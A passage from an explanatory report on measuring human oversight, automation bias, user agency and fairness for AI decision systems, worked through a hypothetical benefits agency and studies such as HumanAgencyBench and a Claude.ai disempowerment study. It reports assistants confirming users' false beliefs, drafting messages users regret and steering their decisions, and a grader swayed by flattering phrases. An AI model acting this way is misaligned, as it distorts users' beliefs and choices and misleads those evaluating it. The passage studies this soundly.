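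The calculation assumes that both kinds of impression follow normal curves with the same spread, which may not be true of complicated applications. The formulas also fail when a rate is exactly 0 or 1, as in March, when caseworkers caught every wrong refusal and overturned no correct ones. Analysts usually avoid this by adding half an override and one case to each group, so that 50 out of 50 becomes 50.5 out of 51, or 99%. Neither number reflects how much harm the missed errors do.

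### How many errors a test needs

A test of 2,000 cases would take up a whole month's review time, so the agency will want a smaller one. How small depends on how much uncertainty it can accept. For a detection rate H measured on n errors, the 95% interval is approximately

H ± 1.96 × √(H(1 − H)/n).

With 50 planted errors and a detection rate of 60%, this gives an interval of 46% to 74%. That is enough to show that caseworkers are missing the 80% target, but they could be catching anywhere from about half of the wrong refusals to nearly three quarters. To show that they meet the target, they would have to find at least 45 of the 50, which would put the whole interval above 80%. To measure a rate of about 80% to within five percentage points, the agency would need around 246 planted errors.

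The interval also treats every decision as independent. If three of the 12 caseworkers are responsible for most of the misses, the true uncertainty is larger. Dividing 50 errors among 12 people leaves about four each, far too few to judge anyone individually.

The agency could use natural errors instead of planted ones. Since one recommended refusal in 20 is wrong, finding 50 takes about 1,000 reviews, or 167 hours of caseworkers' time. A single caseworker would need six months to see that many. Experienced staff would also have to decide all 1,000 cases afresh, because nobody knows in advance which 50 are wrong.

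Planting errors saves that second round of decisions only if the agency already knows the right answers, and it reduces the number of reviews only if errors are more common in the test than in real work. With 50 errors among 250 cases, caseworkers would need about 42 hours instead of 167. The shorter test measures the rate of false overrides less precisely, because it includes only 200 correct refusals. If caseworkers overturned ten of them, or 5%, the true rate could plausibly be from 3% to 9%.

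A more serious problem is that one case in five would now be wrong, rather than one in 20. Caseworkers who keep finding errors will expect more of them, and may read more carefully or override on weaker grounds. Suppose sensitivity stays at 1.90 but the criterion falls from 0.70 to 0.40. The detection rate would rise from 60% to about 71%, and the false override rate from 5% to about 9%. The agency would record an improvement in detection of about 11 percentage points, although its caseworkers had become no better at recognising wrong refusals. A short test with so many errors also cannot reproduce the boredom of reviewing 40 correct refusals in a row.

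AESIA's guide doesn't specify how many errors to plant. It is reasonable to use a high share of errors when comparing two versions of a screen, because the extra vigilance affects both versions. To find out whether caseworkers meet the 80% target, the agency should keep the normal share of one in 20, even though the test will take longer. It could also run a short block with each share. If the false override rate is much higher in the block with more errors, caseworkers have probably lowered their threshold for overriding.

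### Testing for automation bias

The 40 missed errors do not prove automation bias, because caseworkers might have refused some of these applicants without the system's recommendation. The agency can test for automation bias by having the same caseworkers decide similar cases with and without the recommendation.

Caseworkers would remember an application they had already decided, so the agency needs two equally difficult sets of cases, A and B. Every caseworker decides both sets, but half see recommendations only for set A and the other half only for set B. Within each half, some start with the recommendations and some without, so that practice and tiredness affect both conditions equally. Suppose the results are as follows.

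| Decision | Without the recommendation | With the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing someone who qualifies, when the system wrongly recommends refusal | 20% | 40% |
| Granting to someone who doesn't qualify, when the system correctly recommends refusal | 12% | 5% |

When the system is wrong, its advice doubles the caseworkers' error rate. In a normal month, the advice causes 20 of the 40 missed errors, and caseworkers would have made the other 20 anyway. Removing the advice would bring wrong refusals down to the limit of 20, but it would also raise the number of people wrongly granted the benefit from 95 to 228 a month.

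In another design, people decide before they see the advice and can then change their minds. This shows who switched from a right answer to a wrong one. However, committing to an answer first may protect people from automation bias, so the design could underestimate how much the advice influences caseworkers who normally see it as soon as they open a case.

### Following biased advice

Errors are harder to notice when each recommendation looks reasonable and the bias appears only across many cases. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), a study led from the University of Washington, examined this with 528 people recruited online. Participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three candidates to interview. Four of the candidates were similarly qualified, two of them White and two Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth was unqualified and served as an attention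 check. Participants who avoided the fifth therefore had to choose more candidates from one group than the other.

Each participant went through this four times, first without advice and then with three kinds of simulated AI recommendations in random order. One kind was neutral, one had a moderate bias modelled on real language models, and one recommended only candidates from one group. For well-paid jobs the results were:

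| AI advice | How often the AI favoured White candidates | How often participants did |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias towards White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias against White candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias against White candidates | 0% | 9% |

Participants showed no clear preference when they decided alone, but with moderately biased advice they reproduced the bias almost exactly. They resisted only the most extreme advice, and only slightly. The pattern was similar for low-paid jobs.

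Participants' opinions of the advice were an unreliable guide to how much it affected them. Those who called the recommendations poor were still about 45% less likely to favour White candidates for well-paid jobs when the AI recommended only non-White candidates. This is a problem for any checklist that asks overseers whether they are aware of automation bias, because they can sincerely answer yes and still follow the advice.

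The study has limits as a test of oversight. The four candidates were equally good, so no single choice was wrong and no one can calculate a detection rate from these decisions. Following the advice was also an easy way to break a tie. The participants weren't professional recruiters, and the round without advice always came first, so practice may have affected the results. Wilson and colleagues also discarded 345 of the 2,300 rounds (15%) because the participant had chosen the unqualified candidate. That makes sense in an experiment about bias, but an employer can't discard the decisions its staff make when they aren't paying attention.

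Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre got a different result when they tested professionals. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), they recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each participant chose whom to hire or lend to from each of 12 pairs of applicants. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers for five minutes or decided how much borrowed money to repay, and the professionals earned more if they chose someone who had done well.

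One group of 460 participants decided alone. Another 474 received grades from a "fair" AI system that ignored gender and nationality. A third group of 477 received grades from a "generic" system that used both and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told participants in the two AI groups which system they had, and warned those with the generic system that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

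Despite the warning, the professionals followed the generic system as often as others followed the fair one, which was not very often. Even when the AI gave one applicant a clearly better grade, they chose that person only about 55% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Most would have earned more by always following the advice, but Gaudeul and colleagues had no separate data for testing their models and may have overestimated how well the models would work elsewhere.

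The advice still changed who was chosen. The professionals favoured women when deciding alone. They lost this preference with the fair system and discriminated against women with the generic one. The generic system also led to discrimination against Italians, and the fair one did not remove bias by nationality. Throughout, people's choices reflected the preferences they had stated beforehand.

Gaudeul and colleagues describe the professionals' behaviour as algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias, while Wilson and colleagues' participants followed the advice closely. The tasks may explain much of this contrast. The professionals could see differences in income, education and interview scores, which gave them other reasons for choosing someone. Wilson and colleagues had removed such differences.

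In both studies, biased advice produced biased results. A high rate of disagreement doesn't show that overseers are correcting a bias, because they may disagree at random or in favour of people they like. Checks on how groups are treated belong to the systemic layer that Gaube and colleagues recommend. The agency can build one into its test by planting the same kinds of error in applications from different groups and comparing how often overseers detect them.

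### Arguments, research and training

Overseers who follow wrong advice may need better help with judging it. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested two kinds of help with GPT-4, a language model from 2023. In the first study, 192 people answered difficult questions with two possible answers. They knew the model was usually right, and it was right on 75% of the questions. All participants could discuss the question with the model, but half first read its arguments for both answers.

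The arguments made people more accurate when the model was wrong but gave no advantage overall. A researcher who tested only wrong answers would have recommended using the arguments. The benefits agency could make the same mistake if it judged a new screen only by planted errors. A screen that casts doubt on every recommendation would help reviewers catch wrong refusals, but it would also make them more likely to overturn correct ones.

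In the second study, participants read long answers from the model and checked them online, and some used research guidance that the model had written. With or without this guidance, participants became more confident in the model's answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong. Giving people more time to check therefore does not necessarily help. A caseworker with a payslip may do better than someone searching the web about an unfamiliar subject, because the payslip can directly contradict the system, but the agency would have to test that too.

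Explanations have a mixed record as well. Wilson and colleagues cite experiments in which explanations reduced over-reliance, but the effect depended on the type of explanation, and explanations helped more in difficult tasks. Gaudeul and colleagues showed their professionals how each characteristic had contributed to an applicant's grade, so those who used the generic system could see that it gave men a better grade for being men. They still followed it as readily as others followed the fair system. Since everyone with an AI system saw such explanations, the experiment can't show whether the professionals would have done worse without them.

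There is less evidence for training overseers than its popularity suggests. Sterz and colleagues report inconsistent benefits from training overseers and from showing them how confident a system is. Wilson and colleagues had some participants take an implicit association test before choosing candidates. The test, which some employers use in bias training, is a sorting task that measures how quickly people connect a racial group with an idea such as high status. Taking it first seemed to increase the selection of candidates who didn't fit the stereotype by about 13%, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. The result justifies a larger trial but gives only weak support for buying a training course.

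The agency can evaluate its training by planting errors before and after the course. It must use different cases each time, and different ones again for practice, or it will only measure what caseworkers remember. It also needs to plant enough errors to estimate the improvement precisely. If the detection rate rose from 60% to 80% with 50 errors in each round, the 95% interval for the improvement would run from about 2.5 to 37.5 percentage points, so the course might have helped a lot or barely at all. Some improvement could also come from practice with the test, so the agency should train half of the caseworkers first and compare them with the rest.

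### When oversight helps

The broadest evidence is Vaccaro and colleagues' review of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023, as summarised by Recchia and colleagues. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, although this was not true of the subset of studies from 2022 and 2023. Working together tended to reduce performance in making decisions and improve it in creating content. The combination usually did better than either alone when people were better than the AI at the task, but adding a person usually made the results worse when the AI was better.

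This seems to support Green, because organisations often introduce an AI system where they expect it to do better than people. Sterz and colleagues point out the irony that the people whose weaknesses the system is meant to overcome then have to oversee it. But they also cite cases in which operators identified a system's errors, so the claim that people can't oversee AI systems is too general.

Whether oversight works may depend on what overseers know that the system doesn't. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment with more encouraging results, in which people who consulted a language model did better than either people or the model alone. On questions of factual knowledge, participants were less likely to be right when they had exchanged more than one message with the model. They may have succeeded simply by answering what they knew themselves and otherwise accepting the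 model's answer. The advantage people get from their own knowledge shrinks as models learn more, but a caseworker can also have information from a document or a phone call that the system never had access to. The professionals Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed likewise saw their own value in judging an applicant's particular situation, and they wanted clearer guidance on when to override the system.

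Recchia and colleagues recommend comparing any form of oversight with simply accepting the AI's answers. If the benefits agency's caseworkers accepted every recommended refusal, 1,900 of 2,000 decisions would be right, or 95%. If they corrected 60 errors but overturned 95 correct refusals, as in the test, 1,865 would be right. That is about 93%, so the caseworkers make the system worse when it is judged by accuracy alone.

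But accuracy counts both kinds of mistake equally, and the agency introduced oversight to protect people from wrong refusals. Caseworkers reduce these from 100 a month to 40 but add 95 mistaken grants. Leaving aside the cost of the reviews, that is worthwhile if a wrong refusal is more than 95/60, or about 1.6, times as bad as a mistaken grant. Most people would probably agree that it is, since a wrong refusal can leave someone without money for rent. The agency would still be missing its own target, and it would know that 40 people a month were still being wrongly refused.

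## Measuring the agency of users and affected people

Better oversight at the benefits agency would prevent some wrong refusals, but it would not help applicants who are still refused to understand or challenge the decision. It also would not help people who use an AI assistant at home, where there is usually no overseer. Both groups need requirements that protect their own ability to decide.

### Six parts of human agency

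Human agency is too broad to test as a whole, but a team can split it into parts and look for a measure of each.

| Part | Possible measure | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing that an AI is involved | Share of people who can afterwards describe the AI's role | They may know and still have no say |
| Understanding enough to choose | Share who correctly predict what each option would lead to | A test covers only the consequences its designers thought of |
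| Freedom from manipulation | Difference between people's choices on a neutral screen and on the real one | Somebody has to decide what counts as neutral |
| A real option to refuse | Share who decline the AI, and what it costs them in time and money | Few refusals may mean that people are content or that refusing is too costly |
| A way to contest | Share of wrong decisions that people get corrected | Nobody knows how many wrong decisions went unchallenged |
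| Keeping one's own skills | Performance without the AI, before and after months of use | Not every lost skill matters |

Understanding depends on the person as well as on the explanation. Kowald and colleagues therefore want people who oversee AI systems or are affected by them to have the skills to judge these systems. Tests of understanding should include people with little experience of AI.

People may have the option to refuse on paper but find it hard to use. Suppose benefits applicants can ask a caseworker to decide without the AI system, but then have to wait six weeks instead of two. If only 1% ask, the agency can't tell whether the others trust the system or need the money sooner. It could make the waiting times equal for a month and see how many more people ask.

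A satisfaction score is easier to collect than any of these measures, but it doesn't replace them. A tenant who has a chatbot write every message to her landlord may be very satisfied with it but find a year later that she can't argue about a repair on her own.

Psychologists have questionnaires that come closer to measuring agency. In *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026), students used six items from the Learning Climate Questionnaire to rate how far a tutor supported their autonomy. Separate questions covered enjoyment and satisfaction, so a likeable tutor who made all the decisions could score high on those but low on autonomy support.

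The statements in a questionnaire determine which effects on agency it can detect. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) includes a questionnaire with broad statements such as "I feel pressured in my life", which a single AI system will rarely change much. In *Autonomy for Older Adult-Agent Interaction* (2025), An plans narrower questions, such as whether older people feel able to direct a conversation with an AI agent and change its settings. In *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (2025), one statement about personal agency is that the right resources or tools help the person achieve their goals. Someone who can do nothing without a chatbot could fully agree with that statement. A team can catch such cases by adding a questionnaire on dependence, such as the AI Dependence Scale that researchers used with young adults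 for *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026).

No questionnaire can reveal manipulation that people haven't noticed. To find that, researchers have to look at how the AI system behaves.

### Scoring how assistants behave

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 language models on six behaviours expected to support human agency. It defines agency as a person's capacity to shape their future deliberately by acting in their environment.

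| Behaviour | What the simulated user does | What earns a high score | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask Clarifying Questions | Leaves out crucial information | Asking for it | 24.2% |
| Avoid Value Manipulation | Puts an odd value, such as a love of palindromes, above money | Helping without steering the user back to money | 42.1% |
| Correct Misinformation | Includes one false claim in a dense paragraph | Correcting it without being asked | 39.6% |
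| Defer Important Decisions | Asks the assistant to make a major life decision | Leaving the decision to the user | 39.2% |
| Encourage Learning | Asks for guidance without the answer | Giving hints and guiding questions | 33.5% |
| Maintain Social Boundaries | Proposes a personal or professional relationship | Declining and explaining the risks | 33.0% |

The researchers built the test mostly with language models. For each behaviour, GPT-4.1 wrote 3,000 candidate messages from instructions, a few handwritten examples and a random detail about the user's life, such as a choice between two job offers. The same model then rated the candidates, and the researchers kept the 2,000 it rated highest. They grouped these into 500 clusters of similar messages and took the most central message from each, which gave 500 tests per behaviour and 3,000 in all.

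Another model, o3, scored the responses. It started each one at ten points and deducted points for listed faults. Under Encourage Learning, an assistant lost seven points for giving the complete solution and four for asking no guiding questions. In one test, a statistics student wanted help working out why adjusted R-squared, a measure of fit, fell as he added variables. An assistant that suggested an experiment with random variables scored ten, while one that explained the reason outright scored zero.

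Scores varied widely between developers, and none led on every measure. Anthropic's models averaged 59.5% on deferring important decisions, compared with 26.1% for OpenAI's and 17.8% for xAI's, but they had the lowest average on avoiding value manipulation, at 25.1%. Newer models did not always score higher. Three Claude 3.5 models scored around 90% on maintaining social boundaries, while the Claude 4 models scored between 12% and 24%.

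To check o3's marking, Sturgeon and colleagues had 468 people assess 900 of the responses. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, o3's agreement with the average human score was 0.58, while individual people's agreement with the average of the others was only 0.32. The model therefore matched the common opinion better than a single person did, but people's opinions also varied a great deal.

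Even perfect agreement would show only that people and the model rated the same responses highly. The judge model sees a single reply, so its score can't measure whether the student learned anything. It may also give higher scores for certain phrases. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) reported in *Who's in Charge?* that a model they used as a grader sometimes rated identical advice differently because one version added words like "but you know best". A developer who trained an assistant to do well on such a test might get one that makes people's decisions for them and then tells them the choice is theirs. Sturgeon and colleagues advise developers not to treat their scores as targets.

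Newer models also have trouble in longer conversations. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, in simulated conversations of up to six turns. On agency and purpose, the models showed the desired behaviour in 56.0% of the relevant conversations and avoided the harmful behaviour in 43.9%. On learning and skills, the figures were 45.9% and 16.3%, the lowest of all 14 areas. When a user was considering two jobs, one assistant began with a recommendation. Another analysed a student's data for an essay and gave little feedback.

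In 83.3% of the cases that human experts reviewed, their majority opinion matched the verdict of the model that judged these conversations. But the simulated users had instructions to persist and change tactics, and reviewers rated the pressure as significant or extreme in 71% of a sample. The results therefore show how assistants respond under pressure and can't be used to estimate how often the same things happen in everyday use.

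### Disempowerment in real conversations

Sharma and colleagues looked for such problems in 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's assistant. They consider people disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs about it are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions don't fit their values.

A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. For example, an assistant might confirm a delusion, judge whether the user is a good person, or write all of the user's romantic messages. Severe potential to distort beliefs was the most common kind, at 0.076% of conversations, about one in 1,300. Severe potential to distort value judgements or actions was rarer, but each occurred in more than one in 10,000 conversations. At 100 million conversations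 a day, 0.076% would be 76,000 conversations.

Some conversations also contained signs that the harm had occurred. In 0.048%, users had adopted false beliefs, and in 0.018% they had acted against their values. Some had sent a message the assistant had drafted and immediately regretted it, writing comments like "it wasn't me". These figures are probably too low, because many people who regret a message never go back to tell the chatbot.

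The rate also varies widely by topic. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those on software development. A company that offers relationship advice therefore can't conclude from the overall rate that its own risk is low.

The same study shows why satisfaction is a poor proxy for agency. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. So did conversations in which users had adopted false beliefs. Ratings were below average where users had acted against their values, and those users had often expressed regret. Users apparently give lower ratings for this kind of harm only once they notice it.

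These rates are rough estimates. Claude models classified the conversations, and more than 95% of their ratings were within one level of a human's. But the scale has only four levels, and several of the main results count moderate and severe cases but not mild ones, so a one-level difference can change whether a case is counted. The study also covers only one company's assistant and assesses each conversation separately, so it would miss someone who hands over more decisions from month to month.

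*Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) gives a more reassuring figure. It sorted about 250,000 conversations by who was in charge and found that the human led and the AI assisted in 72%, while the AI worked alone or with minimal human input in 18.2%. But leading is only one aspect of agency. A woman who gives a chatbot detailed instructions for an angry letter to her sister is leading, even if the chatbot has convinced her that her sister did something she never did.

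### Keeping one's own skills

Deskilling, the loss of skills that people no longer practise, takes longer to measure because it develops over months. *ComBodied Agents* (2026) proposes testing whether repeated help from an AI leaves people more or less able to act on their own. Warning signs include fewer attempts without the AI and distress when it is unavailable. The test needs a baseline, ideally measured before people start using the system.

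The benefits agency's test for automation bias provides an imperfect baseline, because its caseworkers already used the system at the time. Those who didn't see the recommendation wrongly refused 20% of the applicants whom the system would have wrongly refused. Suppose the figure is 30% a year later. The caseworkers may have lost skill, but the cases may also have been harder, or experienced colleagues may have left. To find out, the agency could have a randomly chosen half of the caseworkers decide one case each day before seeing the recommendation. If that half stays at 20% and the other half rises to 30%, lack of practice is the likely cause. With six people in each half, the agency would need many cases and probably more than one round of testing to be confident.

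Sharma and colleagues argue that deskilling disempowers people only if they needed the skill to see the world accurately, to know what they value or to act on it. They give navigating by the stars as an example of a skill that people with satellite navigation can lose without much harm. Caseworkers also need their skills to oversee the system. If they can't judge an application alone, they will struggle to recognise a wrong recommendation or to take over when someone stops the system.

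### What users ask for and what they may need later

It is not obvious that a developer should stop an adult, who knows her own life, from having a chatbot write all her letters. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that an experienced user may prefer a quick guess to a clarifying question, and that some people would consider it appropriate for an AI built as a companion to agree to be one, though their benchmark gives both responses lower scores. Sharma and colleagues warn that an AI which replaces a user's value judgements with its own may disempower that person, even if the intent is good. A developer who decides that people ought to write their own letters comes close to replacing their judgement in the same way.

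A request is weak evidence of what someone wants if the assistant helped shape it. Some users in Sharma and colleagues' study repeatedly asked Claude to confirm that others were persecuting them, and built on each confirmation. Giving them what they asked for did not help them run their own lives, yet most of those who had taken on false beliefs showed no regret.

HumanAgencyBench covers both ideas of agency, since an assistant scores well on value manipulation by going along with the user and on important decisions by declining to. Sturgeon and colleagues note that xAI's Grok did well on the four behaviours that tend to fit with following instructions and worst on the two that most require resisting them. Averaging all six scores would hide this pattern. The learning tests don't help settle the dispute because the simulated students ask not to be given the answer, so an assistant that gives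 it anyway fails on either view.

The dispute is easier to settle for one part of agency at a time. An assistant should correct a factual error even if the user wants it confirmed, because wanting a belief confirmed doesn't make it true. People may reasonably give up a skill, though, if they know what they are losing and can change their minds. An assistant could ask whether the user wants a finished letter or help with writing one, and remember the answer. After three months, the developer could ask whether the user still agrees with that choice, but someone who has become dependent may no longer be able to imagine choosing differently.

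Other people's interests can also override a user's preference. The benefits agency can require its caseworkers to practise, because their mistakes harm applicants. Sharma and colleagues would put immediate safety ahead of empowerment when someone is in acute crisis.

### The rights of people the system decides about

Applicants for a benefit didn't choose the AI system, so their agency depends on their rights against the organisation that uses it. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right doesn't apply if a contract requires the decision, if a law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Even then, people must be able to give their point of view, contest the decision and have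 a human intervene.

The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this article broadly in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA case. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. When she asked about her data, SCHUFA described its scoring method in broad terms but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that its customers made the actual decisions.

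The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, an insufficient score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. The Court also wanted to close a gap, because if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score and the lender usually couldn't. The Court added that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so an organisation can breach it even if nobody complains.

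The ruling makes it risky for the benefits agency to rely on a caseworker's signature as proof of a human decision. But a high acceptance rate doesn't prove that caseworkers are just approving whatever the system recommends, because even caseworkers who made no mistakes would accept 95% of the recommended refusals. The agency would get better evidence by measuring whether caseworkers open the documents and how much their decisions change when they don't see the recommendation.

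Caseworkers don't review the 8,000 recommended grants. The wording of Article 22 makes no exception for favourable decisions, so the agency should also check that national law authorises these unreviewed grants and provides the necessary safeguards.

Article 22 may still change, because the European Commission has proposed amending it in a package separate from the Digital Omnibus on AI. EDRi (2026), a digital rights group, objected that the proposal would move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. According to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, a draft compromise among member states no longer included the change. The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026) but still have to negotiate with Parliament. The existing article applies until the two agree on a new law.

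The AI Act adds a right to an explanation. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, people can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. The right covers most of the high-risk uses in Annex III, including public benefits. It applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

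AlgoSoc argues that this right may have limited practical effect, because the GDPR already contains an equivalent one. The right in Article 86 could still help the agency's applicants. It applies to decisions made "on the basis of" an AI system's output, so a refusal can qualify even if a caseworker reviewed it carefully. But the article sets no deadline and doesn't entitle anyone to a new decision.

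The starting date of Article 86 is also uncertain. Austria's Sozialministerium (2025) gave it as 2 August 2026, before the EU postponed the high-risk rules for Annex III uses to December 2027. Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems but is in a different chapter from those rules, so it is unclear whether the postponement covers it. The agency's safest option is to provide explanations now.

### Targets for contesting a decision

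These rights define what the benefits agency must offer, but the agency has to decide how well the process should work. It could set three targets.

| | Target | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Every refusal letter discloses the AI's role, gives the reason and explains how to appeal, and at least 18 of 20 applicants who read it can explain all three | Whether they have the time and confidence to appeal |
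| Time to a human decision | A caseworker who did not handle the original application decides at least 90% of appeals within 15 working days | Whether the caseworker looked at the case properly |
| Appeals upheld | Caseworkers uphold at least 90% of appeals from people who qualify | People who qualify but never appeal |

The agency should measure time from when the applicant sends the appeal, and count every appeal still open after 15 days as late. If it counted only finished cases, an appeal still waiting after six months wouldn't appear in the figures.

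The third target covers only people who qualify. To measure it, experienced staff have to decide a sample of appeals again without knowing how each was decided the first time. A target for the share of all appeals upheld would be easier to measure, but a minimum would encourage caseworkers to grant weak appeals, and a maximum would encourage them to reject good ones.

The number of appeals is even harder to interpret. In the following two months, the agency's records would look exactly the same.

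| | Few errors, easy appeals | More errors, hard appeals |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals that reach applicants | 10 | 40 |
| Wrongly refused people who appeal and win | 8 | 8 |
| People who don't qualify, appeal and lose | 12 | 12 |
| **Appeals on record** | **20** | **20** |
| **Share upheld** | **40%** | **40%** |
| Wrongly refused people who get nothing | 2 | 32 |

A manager who saw only the two rows in bold might conclude in both months that applicants were mostly content. To tell the months apart, experienced staff can make fresh decisions on a random sample of unchallenged refusals. In the second month, about 1,825 people don't appeal, and 32 of them qualify. A sample of 200 would contain three or four of those 32 on average, with only about a 3% chance of containing none. In the first month, most such samples would contain none. Deciding 200 cases at ten minutes each would take about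 33 hours. One sample can't give a precise rate, so the agency should combine several months' results. It should also ask people why they didn't appeal, since a confusing form and a fear of officials need different remedies.

Suppose the agency then simplifies the form. Of the 40 people it wrongly refuses each month, 32 now appeal and win instead of eight. The simpler form also leads 88 people who don't qualify to appeal, up from 12. The share of appeals upheld falls from 40% to about 27%, although four times as many people get the money they are entitled to. Appeals rise from 20 to 120 a month, and at half an hour each, they take 60 hours to decide instead of ten. Unless the agency plans for those hours, it will miss its 15-day target.

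## Specifying and measuring diversity and fairness

All of the benefits agency's targets so far are averages over everyone who applies, and an average can hide errors that fall mostly on one group. To detect this, the agency has to measure errors for each group separately, which it can only do for groups that appear in its data. If its test cases include no deaf applicants, for example, it cannot measure how often the system is wrong about them. The agency therefore needs diverse test cases before it can measure fairness.

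### Three targets for diversity

A requirement for diversity can refer to the people in the data, the people who can use the system, or the people who help to design and test it. Each needs a separate target. For example, an agency may have excellent data on blind applicants, because caseworkers took their details by phone, and still run a website that those applicants can't use.

| | Possible target for the agency | What it misses |
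|---|---|---|
| Representation in data | The test data include at least 750 eligible applicants from each listed group | Whether the data describe these people correctly |
| Accessibility | At least 18 of 20 applicants who use a screen reader complete an application without help | People with disabilities that nobody recruited for the test |
| Participation | Applicants' organisations review the requirements before the agency signs the contract, and get a written answer | Whether their advice changed anything |

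The AI Act covers the first target. According to the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, the provider of a high-risk system must use training, validation and testing data that are relevant, "sufficiently representative", and as free of errors and complete as possible. The data must have suitable statistical properties for the groups on whom the system will be used and reflect the place and setting of its use. A system that the software company trained on applicants in the capital may misjudge fruit pickers in the countryside. If a system involves no training, these requirements apply only to its testing data.

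"Sufficiently representative" has no numerical threshold and can mean two things. Data are proportionate if a group that makes up 1% of applicants also makes up 1% of the cases. They are sufficient for a test if they include enough people from that group to measure its error rate. A proportionate test set of 2,000 cases would include only 20 people from the group, far too few for this. The company should therefore collect extra test cases from small groups and give those cases less weight when it calculates averages for everyone.

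Article 10 also requires the provider to look for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, especially where a system's outputs influence its later inputs. This could happen at the agency if the company retrained the system on past decisions, because every uncorrected wrong refusal would train the system to repeat it. The provider must also identify gaps in the data and how to address them. This duty is one of the easier ones to verify, because an auditor can check a statement such as "the data include nobody under legal guardianship, so caseworkers decide these applications by hand."

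The agency's records contain only people who applied, so it is hard to tell from them who is missing. If the form exists in only one language, people who can't read it may never appear, and the data will still look representative of applicants. Comparing the records with census figures on low-income households would be more likely to reveal the gap.

Engineers can start from detailed technical rules for accessibility. The AI Act obliges providers of high-risk systems to meet the EU's existing accessibility requirements, and the international Web Content Accessibility Guidelines set exact conditions, such as a contrast of at least 4.5 to 1 between ordinary text and its background. Software can check many of these conditions, but the agency also has to test with people to find out whether someone with a learning disability understands why it refused the application. Small tests are imprecise,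 since a result of 18 out of 20 is compatible with a true success rate below 70%. Caseworkers need accessible software too, because someone who relies on a keyboard can't intervene if the override button works only with a mouse.

Participation has received less attention from engineers. Didar Zowghi and Muneera Bano, researchers at Australia's national science agency, and their colleagues have studied how to write requirements for diversity and inclusion in AI. They collected themes from the literature and designed a template for user stories, which are short statements of who wants what from a system and why. Focus groups then used both to write requirements for two example systems. For a system that assesses applicants' income, a story might read: "As an applicant with irregular income, I want to see which months the system counted, so that I can correct a mistake."

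A story like this links a requirement to a person the team might otherwise forget, but it isn't testable until someone adds a fit criterion, for example that nine in ten such applicants find the list of months within two minutes. Zowghi, Bano and colleagues also had a language model generate stories. This could give a team a long list quickly, but the agency should not count it as participation, because the model has no experience of waiting for a benefit payment and nobody can ask it afterwards whether the finished system helped.

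### Groups too small to measure

The 750 in the table follows from the precision the agency wants. Suppose the system wrongly recommends refusing about 2% of the eligible people in a group, and the agency wants to know this rate to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence. It needs approximately

n = 1.96² × 0.02 × 0.98 / 0.01² ≈ 750

eligible applicants. A group that makes up 1% of applications supplies at most 100 a month. Even if all of them qualified, collecting 750 would take seven and a half months. At the agency's overall rate, about 81 of the 100 qualify, so it would take more than nine months, and the supplier might have updated the system several times by then.

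As with Utah's first 100 patients, a month without errors would prove little about such a group. With 81 eligible applicants and a true error rate of 2%, the system has a 19% chance of making no mistakes about them.

The agency can address this problem in several ways. It can run each new version of the system on closed applications from earlier years, which may supply 750 people at once. Experienced staff have to confirm the right answers, however, and the eligibility rules may have changed. The agency can also change one detail, such as the applicant's nationality, in each of 200 applications and see whether the recommendation changes. That would show whether the system reacts to nationality directly, but not whether it misreads the kinds of income that people of that nationality tend to have. For a group of ten applicants a month, statistics are hardly worth the effort. Instead, a second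 caseworker can decide every refusal afresh, which would take less than half an hour a month at the agency's usual refusal rate.

Combining characteristics makes the groups even smaller. Two sexes, five age bands, four regions of origin and the presence or absence of a disability give 80 combinations, with an average of 125 applicants a month each. If the agency tested each combination against the rest at the usual 5% significance level, it could expect about four false alarms even if there were no real differences. It is better to choose the combinations in advance, with advice from people who know where applicants have difficulty, and to treat any other striking difference as a reason to collect more data.

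### Using sensitive data to find bias

To compare groups, the agency has to know who belongs to them. The GDPR prohibits organisations from processing special categories of personal data, including ethnic origin, religion and health, unless an exception applies. An agency that avoids this information for the sake of privacy can't check whether its system discriminates.

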